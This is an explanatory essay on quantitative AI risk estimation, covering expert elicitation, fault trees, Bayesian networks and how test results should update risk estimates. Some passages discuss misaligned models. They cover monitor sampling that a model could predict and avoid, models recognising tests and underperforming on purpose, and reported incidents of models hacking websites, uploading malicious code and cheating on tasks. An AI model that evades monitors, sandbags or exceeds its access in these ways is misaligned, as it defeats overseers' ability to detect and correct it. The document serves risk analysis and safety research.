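People also pay too little attention to what a tree leaves out. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each branch would be the cause. People who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" about 8%. Another group saw a tree without three of the main branches, including the ignition and the starting system. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47%, but the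 group gave it 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated it.

The same could easily happen with the developer's small tree for the safeguards, which lists three ways past them. It doesn't include an employee who sells access, or someone who steals the model's weights and runs a copy without safeguards. Experts who review the tree will probably give such omissions too little weight, even if the developer adds a branch for "other".

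Listing more possibilities can also push an estimate up. In experiments published in 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the same change raised the estimate from 32% to 53%. The true share of unnatural deaths was under 10%, so the longer list made that estimate much worse. Later experiments by Steven Sloman and colleagues found that the effect can reverse when the listed examples are not typical. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from disease.

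An analyst can raise or lower an estimate by changing how the risk is broken into steps, without learning anything about the risk itself. Adding branches to an OR gate tends to raise the estimate, because analysts assign some probability to every route to disaster they name. The estimate tends to fall when they add stages to a chain, and people in AI safety have argued longer about this second effect.

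### Long chains and low answers

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who break an event into many stages usually fail to imagine how different the world would look if the early stages had already happened. He says they also avoid giving any stage a probability of 95% or more, and forget about other routes to the same outcome. His best-known example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each hurdle gave Trump about a 2% chance of being nominated. Trump won the nomination, and by the last hurdles his chance of clearing each one was far above 50%, because a candidate who has survived that long is strong.

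Underestimating each stage can make the overall estimate far too low. An event with a true probability of 50% could be split into ten stages, each with a conditional probability of about 93%. Someone who cautiously estimates 80% for each stage gets 11% for the whole event.

Critics usually direct this complaint at the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. He asked whether humanity would lose power to AI systems by 2070 in a way that amounted to an existential catastrophe, and split the question into six stages.

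| Stage | Carlsmith's probability, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI agents becomes feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

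The six original probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to above 10%.

Defenders of long chains can reply that direct judgement has the opposite bias. In a 1973 experiment, Maya Bar-Hillel found that people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The chance of drawing seven reds is 48%, so they preferred the worse bet. They had apparently judged the chain by how likely each step was and overlooked how quickly small chances of failure add up. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects this mistake for people who tend to make it.

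An online survey of 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree, also provides a little direct evidence about AI. It asked for the probability of each step towards an AI catastrophe and of the catastrophe overall. The overall estimates roughly matched the products of the steps, which suggests that long chains don't always lead people to give answers far below what they otherwise believe. But respondents gave both answers in the same survey and could have adjusted one to fit the other, and the match doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

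Yudkowsky's complaint looks right about careless chains, and it is most serious for events that are actually likely. For rare events, a careless chain can make the estimate either too low or too high. Suppose an expert believes that 5% of attacks that get past the safeguards succeed, and the developer splits that success into five sub-steps. Consistent answers would average about 55% per sub-step. If the expert instead says 40% for each, the product is 1%, and at 70% it is 17%, yet neither 40% nor 70% sounds unreasonable for a single sub-step. The developer should keep the chain short, ask about each step conditional on the earlier ones, and compare the product with the expert's estimate for the whole.

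### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic applied decomposition to the risk of a model misusing its access inside an organisation, which is far harder to count than cyberattacks. The analysis covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that nothing prevents. Roughly, a computation is misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it.

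Anthropic first sets aside misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose, and harm that arrives by any route other than eight listed pathways. These pathways include hiding flaws in code to help future models, and escaping to outside computers. It argues separately that both of the excluded risks are low. The remainder splits according to whether anyone has reason to think the misalignment exists (known or unknown), and whether it appears across a broad range of inputs (pervasive) or only in circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss (context-dependent):

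covered risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent

each term = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

Words take the place of numbers in the result.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
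| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with probability | Low |

In the table's row for unknown pervasive misalignment, nothing limits the harm and mitigation is only "somewhat likely", so the argument depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very improbable. For known misalignment, which certainly exists, the argument is instead that the examples so far aren't catastrophic and that the company would catch worse ones.

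thezvi agrees that the sums and products are correct but calls them accounting identities, which are true by definition. Any risk is either known or unknown, and any expected harm can be written as a probability times a size. About the three factors, the blogger's comment is "sure, if you could measure these things." For most of the table nobody can. There is no count of models with hidden pervasive misalignment from which to take a rate, and the ratings rest on tests, experience with earlier models and the company's judgement. The identity is still useful to a critic, who can now say which factor is wrong instead of objecting to the conclusion as a whole. It supplies no information about the factors themselves.

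One factor is partly measurable, since a company can plant bad behaviour and count how often its monitors flag it. thezvi reports that a second filtering stage in Anthropic's monitoring cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also threw out most of the real cases. One monitor checks 25% of the occasions when common coding agents might take an action with a large effect. If a misaligned model tried something on five such occasions, and its tries were independent of the sampling, the probability that at least one would be sampled is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. With ten tries, it rises to 94%. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the places where its monitoring doesn't look.

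The company's case that it would catch reversible harm inside its own systems also depends on a series of steps. A misaligned model would probably try several times, some tries would happen where monitors look, staff would notice at least one, and they would then be able to stop the harm. If each of these four steps had a 90% chance of happening, to use an invented figure, all four would happen 66% of the time. thezvi particularly doubts that staff would notice. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

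The factors also depend on each other. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade checks on their behaviour. It acknowledges that many of its other claims depend on this one. Its track-record argument for Mythos Preview similarly depended on earlier models being poor at concealment. Here are invented numbers for the row on unknown pervasive misalignment, with a 10% chance that the first claim is false.

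| | If the models can't hide it (90%) | If they can (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the misalignment | 0.1% | 10% | 1.09% |
| Share left unmitigated | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Product | 0.01% | 9% | 0.91% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.2%, but the true average of the product is 0.91%, more than four times as high. Almost all of that 0.91% comes from the case in which the first claim is false. thezvi makes the same point without numbers when rejecting the claim that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated. If such misalignment exists, the company hasn't detected it and so is unlikely to have mitigated it.

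The list of eight pathways may be incomplete, as in the example of the car that won't start. Anthropic's claim that "threat modeling is sufficient" amounts to giving a low probability to all the pathways not on the list. thezvi objects that the company chose the eight pathways and then worked out defences against them, so success against those eight is poor evidence about a ninth. The blogger also thinks the threat model concentrates on models that do damage on purpose and leaves out incidental harm, which has already occurred. Much of the harm in the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face hack was incidental, including damage to a training pipeline.

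METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed this part of Anthropic's report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the company's internal version of the report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. A reviewer can doubt an argument and still accept its conclusion for other reasons. Anthropic also relied on more than the table for its own rating, which it raised from "very low" to "low" after what Axios describes as recent cybersecurity incidents.

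### Narrow questions or the direct one

If a tree adds so many assumptions, a developer might do better to describe the model to its experts and ask them directly for the probability of the example event. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, made roughly this argument in a 2026 online exchange with Jakub Kryś, who works on the nonprofit SaferAI's cyber risk models. For those models, SaferAI asks experts narrow questions, such as how likely a given type of attacker is to carry out a given technique against a given target with an AI model's help, and then combines the answers.

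Roger guessed that cybersecurity experts would be more accurate if asked directly about the damage, because they would consider factors that the multiplication leaves out. If attacks are very profitable, many more people will attempt them. If losses mount, defenders will spend more, the easiest targets will already have been hit, and governments may step in. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Roger thought leaving out a factor that large would cause a larger error than giving rough answers to the narrow questions.

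The example event shows how much the feedback from profit could matter. With the original inputs, each attempt has a 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 chance of success. If every success inspires ten more attempts within the same year, each attempt leads to 0.15 further attempts on average. The total then grows from 20 to 20 / (1 − 0.15), or about 24, and the risk rises only from 0.6% to 0.7%. If a better model then makes attacks five times as likely to succeed, each attempt leads to 0.75 further ones, the total grows to 80, and the expected number of events is 0.12. That is 17 times the expected number before the improvement, while in the simple chain it would be 5 times. Defenders' reactions, which the simple chain also leaves out, could cancel some or all of this effect.

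Kryś replied that experts in SaferAI's workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that their answers were easier to combine. The experts often disagreed about what even narrow questions meant, so Kryś worried that a broad question would leave each of them picturing a different scenario. An explicit model also shows which steps contribute most to the risk, which helps a developer decide what to fix. Kryś pointed to older research in which detailed questions had produced better estimates, but granted that it might not apply to models of this type. Kryś also conceded that SaferAI's models treat their inputs as independent, and that combining the answers might undo the gain from asking easier questions. Modelling the dependence would require more estimates from the experts, and those might be poor.

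Roger was not impressed that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If they agree on every narrow fact and still disagree about the total risk, they must disagree about how the facts fit together. An organiser who asks only the narrow questions and combines the answers using their own model hides that disagreement, and most of the experts might reject the model.

Roger seems right, and the objection is most serious when the organiser is the developer. A company that picks the steps and decides which to treat as independent can influence the answer without changing any expert's estimate. But Kryś's point about fixing things still holds. A developer given only a direct answer of 2% can't tell from it whether to spend the next month on better filters or on stricter vetting. Roger also supported asking experts to explain their forecasts, with explicit models where useful, and wanted better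 data on narrow questions to inform a judgement about the overall risk.

The two approaches are easy to combine. Each expert can give a direct probability for the example event before seeing any tree, then answer the narrow questions, and then say whether the tree is missing anything. If someone's direct answer is 2% and their own inputs multiply to 0.6%, they can look for the reason. It may be a public jailbreak, a wave of copycats or a number they had never thought about. They should be free to change either answer, but if they only adjust the inputs until the product is 2%, the second answer just repeats the first.

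## From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

A developer's tests show which hacking tasks an AI model can solve, but a release decision needs an estimate of the damage people would do with it. Touzet and colleagues describe a capability score as an input to a risk model rather than its output. SaferAI's cyber risk models, which Roger and Kryś argued about, try to estimate harm from capability scores, mostly by asking specialists how much better attackers would do with an AI model that can solve a given task.

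### A method in six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the procedure behind these models. The researchers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The standard categories in cybersecurity give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the researchers keep a small set of plausible scenarios that resemble past attacks and in which AI could help the attacker.

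The second step breaks each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

The baseline comes third. It is the value of each quantity in a world where attackers get no real help from AI. The researchers take it from crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases, and a specialist reviews each scenario. To test the reviewing, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the stated reasons for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but the test involved only one person and gives little evidence about whether reviewers would catch errors that look plausible.

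In the fourth step, the researchers pick key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system's behaviour that each give indirect evidence about one quantity in the risk model. Results from red-teaming (experts trying to get harmful behaviour out of a model), trials of uplift and incident reports could all be used as indicators. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because anyone can rerun them cheaply on each new model, while a red-team exercise is expensive and covers only one model, which will soon be out of date. They look for benchmarks on which the best models still have room to improve, with realistic tasks that can be sorted by difficulty.

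Experts then connect the indicator to the risk model. For each quantity, they see about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate, for example, the chance that attackers succeed at a given step if they have full access to an AI model and this task is the hardest it can solve. A model can solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts follow the IDEA procedure, giving private estimates before and after a discussion.

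The experts' answers give a curve relating benchmark performance to attack success. When a new model comes out, the developer can run the benchmark and read a new estimate off the curve without consulting the experts again, which makes the method attractive to anyone who has to decide within weeks. Drawing the curve is slow, though. A scenario with ten quantities and five tasks requires 50 estimates from each expert, all with ranges and reasons, and can take up to a month of part-time work.

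### Beta distributions and Monte Carlo simulation

The sixth step combines the answers. An expert who gives a best guess and a range has not said how likely each value inside the range is, so the analyst fits a distribution to fill this in. For probabilities, the method uses Beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β:

height of the curve at p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

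peak = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

mean = α / (α + β)

Suppose an expert's best guess is that 25% of attempts in the example event will get past the safeguards, and the expert is 90% sure that the share lies between 10% and 55%. A Beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 7 fits this almost exactly. Its peak is at 25%, but its mean is 30%, because the range extends further above 25% than below it.

The number of attempts has no natural ceiling, so there the method uses a PERT distribution, which is a Beta curve stretched between a lowest value a and a highest value b, with its peak at m:

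mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the curve runs from 5 to 80 attempts and peaks at 20, its mean is 27.5. (Murray and colleagues put the ends somewhat outside the expert's range, since experts admit that the true value may fall outside it.)

Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for every input from its curve, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The table shows five draws for the example event. To keep it short, the chance of success is fixed at 0.05 and the share of successes that are large enough at 0.02, as in the earlier calculation.

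| Draw | Attempts | Share past the safeguards | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 31 | 0.41 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 19 | 0.15 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 48 | 0.36 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.7% |

The five results average about 0.8%. A long simulation would have about the same average, with about nine in ten results between roughly 0.2% and 2%. Multiplying the expert's best guesses, 20 attempts and 25%, gives only 0.5% because best guesses ignore the long upper tails. When there are several experts, the method draws all the inputs for each result from one expert, so that a pessimist's answers are kept together.

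The spread describes how unsure the experts are about averages. It leaves out chance variation around those averages, and Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risk where rare, very large losses make up much of the total. An expected damage of $100 million a year could come from 100 attacks that cost $1 million each, or from a 1% chance of one attack that costs $10 billion. Only the second makes the example event possible. A developer concerned about billion-dollar incidents therefore has to estimate their probability separately, as in the chain for the example event.

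### Seven experts and five hacking puzzles

Before building full models, the researchers tried the expert mapping on a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a cybercrime group would be to develop and deploy its malware successfully after tricking its way into a large American company with targeted emails. The experts started from a 25% baseline without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

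The tasks came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 "capture the flag" puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each puzzle, a rough measure of difficulty. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each of five puzzles. For each one, experts read a description and made a private estimate, discussed it for five minutes in one of two groups, and then revised it.

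Nine experts took part. The researchers dropped the answers of two who had misread the question, and two others left after the first hour, so seven people's estimates remain for the first two puzzles and five for the rest. The averages below come from the experts' individual final answers.

| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A's average | Group B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
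| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The paper concludes that early 2025 models would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

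Group A reasoned that many criminal groups lack technical skill, so a model that supplies it would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves messy, connected problems that isolated puzzles don't capture, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. For the hardest puzzle, everyone in Group A said at least 70% and everyone in Group B said 38%. The average of all five answers is 58%, although no one gave an answer between 38% and 70%.

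The discussions may have created some of this gap. Before any discussion of the first puzzle, six of the seven private estimates were between 25% and 35%. In the first private estimates on the second puzzle, Group A ranged from 35% to 55% and Group B from 25% to 30%. By then, each group had heard only its own arguments, which may have moved them apart. The experts may also have disagreed from the start, with the first puzzle too easy to show it. The sample is too small to tell these explanations apart. Anchoring may also have contributed, since Group B never moved more than 13 points from the 25% it had been given.

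The choice of group matters a lot in a risk model that multiplies its steps together. For the same test result, Group A's 72% would multiply the whole risk by 2.9, and Group B's 38% would multiply it by 1.5. Murray and colleagues call the difference between a test result and its real-world meaning the inference gap, and they argue that building more puzzles of this kind won't close it. They prefer uplift trials, which measure how much people gain from a model on a task close to the real one.

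The workshop also showed that an elicitation question has to specify many details. The experts wanted to know how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the puzzle once or every time. The later method settled the last question with its nine-in-ten rule.

### The nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the full method to nine kinds of attack. It used Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them. For each attack, it compared the baseline with two other scenarios. In one, attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and OpenAI's best coding agent on BountyBench solved 12.5% of the tasks. In the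 other, they have an AI that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

The table shows whether expected yearly damage was higher or lower with the AI of October 2025 than at the baseline. Attackers' skill is rated from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

| Attack | Attackers' skill | Change in expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | 1 | Up, by the largest factor |
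| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Up |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | 2 | Up |
| Flooding websites with traffic | 3 | Up |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | Up |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Down |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Up |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Up |
| Espionage | 5 | Down |

AI can add to the damage through four channels: more attackers, more attempts by each, a better chance of success and more damage per success. No channel dominated across the nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Expected damage was again substantially higher with an AI that had mastered both benchmarks than with the AI of October 2025, and the estimates were generally more uncertain.

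Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, ransomware against small firms. The researchers had approached 43 specialists, and nine accepted. For the other eight models, they used a language model playing five different experts, and one human specialist checked for implausible answers. Where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the humans expected a much larger rise in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower.

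The human experts' average was also above the 75th percentile of their simulated results, so a minority of very high values pulled it up. One expert estimated a quantity at a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task regardless of difficulty. On a panel of nine, mistakes like these can change the result.

The two decreases in the table are probably due largely to how the estimates were made. The simulated experts' written reasons were that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is at least possible. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's, and this alone can lower the mean. Suppose the baseline damage per attack has a lowest value of $1 million, a best guess of $2 million and a highest value of $20 million. The PERT mean is $4.8 million. If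 the estimates for attacks with AI are $1.5 million, $2.5 million and $4 million, the best guess is a quarter higher, but the mean falls to $2.6 million, which could be misread as evidence that AI protects large companies from ransomware.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and suggest relying on comparisons and directions instead. The comparisons also warrant caution, because most are between one language model's answers about different attacks.

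### A network that estimates the chance of crossing a threshold

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, start from the thresholds in developers' safety policies. Most are cut-offs, so a model with a certain ability counts as dangerous and one that falls just short counts as safe. Few contain numbers, though the developer Magic refers to a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws, and an early OpenAI framework used a doubling of attackers' productivity, which OpenAI later removed. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to estimate the probability that a threat has crossed a threshold instead, and they work through AI-assisted phishing as an example.

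A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, with arrows from each node to the nodes it influences. A node might be the quality of the malicious code an AI writes, with states such as "novice" and "expert". A node with no incoming arrows gets one probability for each of its states. Every other node gets a conditional probability table, with one row for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

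Suppose the developer sets a threshold of $100 million in total damage from misuse of the model within a year. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the chance of crossing that threshold depends on two factors.

| Public jailbreak? | Do defenders fix flaws quickly? | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% |
| No | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | 1% |

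If a public jailbreak has a 30% chance, quick fixes have a 50% chance and the two are independent, the overall probability is

0.15 × 40% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.35 × 1% = 9.6%

If someone then posts a jailbreak, only the first two rows still apply, and the probability becomes 25%. Analysts can make this update without questioning the experts again. Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small imaginary sample, which is larger when the expert is more confident. Analysts can then add real observations to the sample as they arrive.

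The problem is that the tables grow quickly. A table for two yes-or-no influences has four rows, and each further influence doubles that number, so ten need 1,024. If each influence has three possible states instead, ten need 59,049. In the puzzle workshop, an expert took 15 minutes over each number. At that pace, filling in 1,024 rows would take 256 hours.

SaferAI's nine models are also Bayesian networks, with the benchmark scores at the top. Each step's chance of success is estimated given only the previous step and the score, which keeps the probability tables small. This is enough to calculate the probability that a whole attack succeeds. But these networks are unreliable for other calculations, such as how much an attacker's success at one step should change our estimate for a much earlier step.

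Another shortcut is the noisy OR gate. The analyst asks how likely each cause is to produce the effect by itself, and combines the causes that are present:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Ten causes then need ten numbers instead of 1,024, provided that each cause works independently of the others. A fuller version adds a "leak", the chance that the effect occurs through a cause nobody listed. For simplicity, SaferAI's method sets the leak to zero. People judged the missing branches badly in the car experiment, so this seems risky, and even a guess of a few percent would be better than zero.

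Jackson and colleagues' network can represent defences as nodes, whereas the nine cyber models leave out how defenders would react to AI. But the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, so Roger's objection about feedback between attackers and defenders applies to both approaches.

The developer in the example can use an estimate of yearly damage, broken down by step, to see where a better filter would reduce damage the most. A probability of crossing a threshold suits a rule set in advance, such as "restrict access if the chance exceeds 10%".

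### Weak points between the score and the harm

Benchmarks saturate quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% later the same year. The strongest models of late 2026 would presumably solve most of the remaining tasks, so the "best AI" in the nine cyber models is now well behind them. Once two models can solve every task, the curve gives them the same risk estimate even if one is far more capable. The curve is also based on the assumption that a model which can solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones, but real models sometimes solve a hard task and fail an easier one.

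A benchmark may not cover the relevant ability at all. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering (manipulating people), but the nine models show the largest effect for phishing. The estimators had to use an AI's ability to break into practice systems to guess how good it would be at deceiving an office worker.

The assumption that attackers have full access to the AI is the most problematic one for a release decision, because developers choose the level of access when they pick a release option. Murray and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that determined attackers could get around the safeguards of 2025, and they suggest multiplying by the probability of getting access once safeguards improve. Without that factor, the nine models would produce the same estimate for general release as for release to vetted users. In the example event, the factor consists of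 the 0.3 share of attempts that get past the safeguards, combined with any effect of vetting on the number of attempts.

Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified, according to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues. Modelling the links between inputs requires the extra estimates that worried Kryś, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of inputs. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs from ten to 45. One shared cause is still worth including. The tests may understate what the AI can do, either because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the AI deliberately underperformed. Every input that relies on the score would then be too low, and Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh any other input in a fuller model.

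The baselines are also hard to estimate, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and nobody has good figures for how often attempts succeed. Baselines can also become outdated as attackers change their methods. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both lock and steal its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them, so a model built on its older attacks reflects a method the group uses less often.

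It is hard to backtest a risk model, which means running it on past conditions and comparing its predictions with what happened. For catastrophes, there are no outcomes to compare the predictions with, and for ordinary cybercrime, the recorded damage varies by source. AI and crime are also changing at the same time, so it is difficult to attribute a bad year to one generation of models.

Still, some of the predictions could be shown to be wrong, which is a strength of the method. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly totals hardly change, something in the model is wrong. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI masters BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal files. Murray and colleagues think security companies could detect a rise that large. They also want to publish predictions for uplift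 trials before the trials take place, which would test single steps much sooner.

### What the 2026 workshop left open

The 22 experts at the workshop did not agree on which type of model suits which AI risk. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks rest on different assumptions, and when two teams model the same attack differently, their answers are hard to compare. The experts also disagreed about how much detail to include. Many doubted that the available data justify elaborate models, because a detailed tree filled with guesses can look more accurate than a simple one without being so.

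Validation was among the least developed areas. The participants proposed partial checks, such as testing one step of a risk model in a trial, or seeing whether the same inputs matter most when different experts supply the numbers. A model can pass the second check and still be wrong. The participants did not agree on how often to update a model, and they left open who should build the models and who should check them.

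They came closest to agreement on using several models instead of looking for a single best one. Two models may give very different figures for yearly damage but both rank stricter vetting above better filters, and that ranking would be enough for a developer deciding what to fix first.

Nobody could say how many scenarios are enough. Any set covers only some of the ways an AI could do harm, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds on the total risk. Suppose a developer's limit is 2%. If the modelled scenarios add up to 3%, the release is over the limit, provided the estimates aren't too high. If they add up to 1%, the developer still doesn't know whether the total is below the limit, because the missing scenarios could add more.

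## Updating the estimate on tests and incidents

Test results keep arriving after a developer has made its first estimate, and reports of incidents follow once people use the model. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each piece of evidence should move the estimate. In odds form:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose the developer estimates a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that its model has a dangerous trait, such as a willingness to attack computers outside its assigned task. The model then takes a safety test that 95% of models without the trait would pass. How much a pass should reassure the developer depends on what percentage of models with the trait would also pass.

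| Models with the trait that pass | Belief in the trait after a pass | Belief after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 67% |

In the first row, the odds after a pass are 1/9 × 0.80/0.95, or about 0.094, which is a probability of 8.6%. The developer has learned almost nothing from this pass, though it could announce it in the same words as the other one.

A developer can estimate how often a dangerous model would pass a test by deliberately training one. Anthropic did this with a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat on tasks, and that variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while Anthropic's ordinary models never did. If every dangerous model behaved like that variant, one clean run would lower a 10% probability that a model is dangerous to 6.4%, and ten independent clean runs would lower it to about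 0.1%. However, a pass is evidence only against the forms of dangerous behavior that the test can trigger. Claude Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but it had already uploaded malicious code to a real public software repository during a different test.

The same rule updates the example event, which had a probability of about 1.7% in the earlier calculation with a 30% chance of a public jailbreak. Suppose outside testers attack the safeguards for two weeks, and such attacks fail against 40% of models that later suffer a public jailbreak and 90% of the others. If the testers fail, the chance of a jailbreak falls from 30% to 16%, and the event's probability falls to about 0.9%. If they succeed, the chance of a jailbreak rises to 72%, and the event's probability rises to 4.2%. The developer would then presumably fix the hole, and the fixed system would need a new test, because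 the 4.2% applies to a system the developer no longer plans to release.

### Tests that a model recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave well only for as long as the test lasts. Take the better test in the table, which only 10% of dangerous models pass. If a dangerous model recognises it with probability *r* and then always behaves, its chance of passing becomes

r + (1 − r) × 0.10

At *r* = 0.5, a pass lowers the estimate only from 10% to 6%. At *r* = 0.78, the better test is no more informative than the worse one. Repeating it doesn't help much, because a model that recognized the first run as a test will probably recognize the next nine.

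Current models are good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 separated the two more sharply in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. It classified about 99% or more of the transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5% of real conversations.

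It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task to tell the models it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research on open-weight models in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had little or no effect on behaviour.

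Models can also do worse on tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respect warnings. All six did worse on the test than in comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly identified what the test measured, but only 23% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, which calls for the opposite behaviour. The tests and real cases were only roughly matched, but the result suggests that a failed test can be misleading too.

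So a developer can't apply a standard discount. It has to estimate both pass rates for its own model and test, and if it has no idea what they are, it should hardly change its probability estimate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator went further and declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

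### What a thousand clean tests can rule out

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

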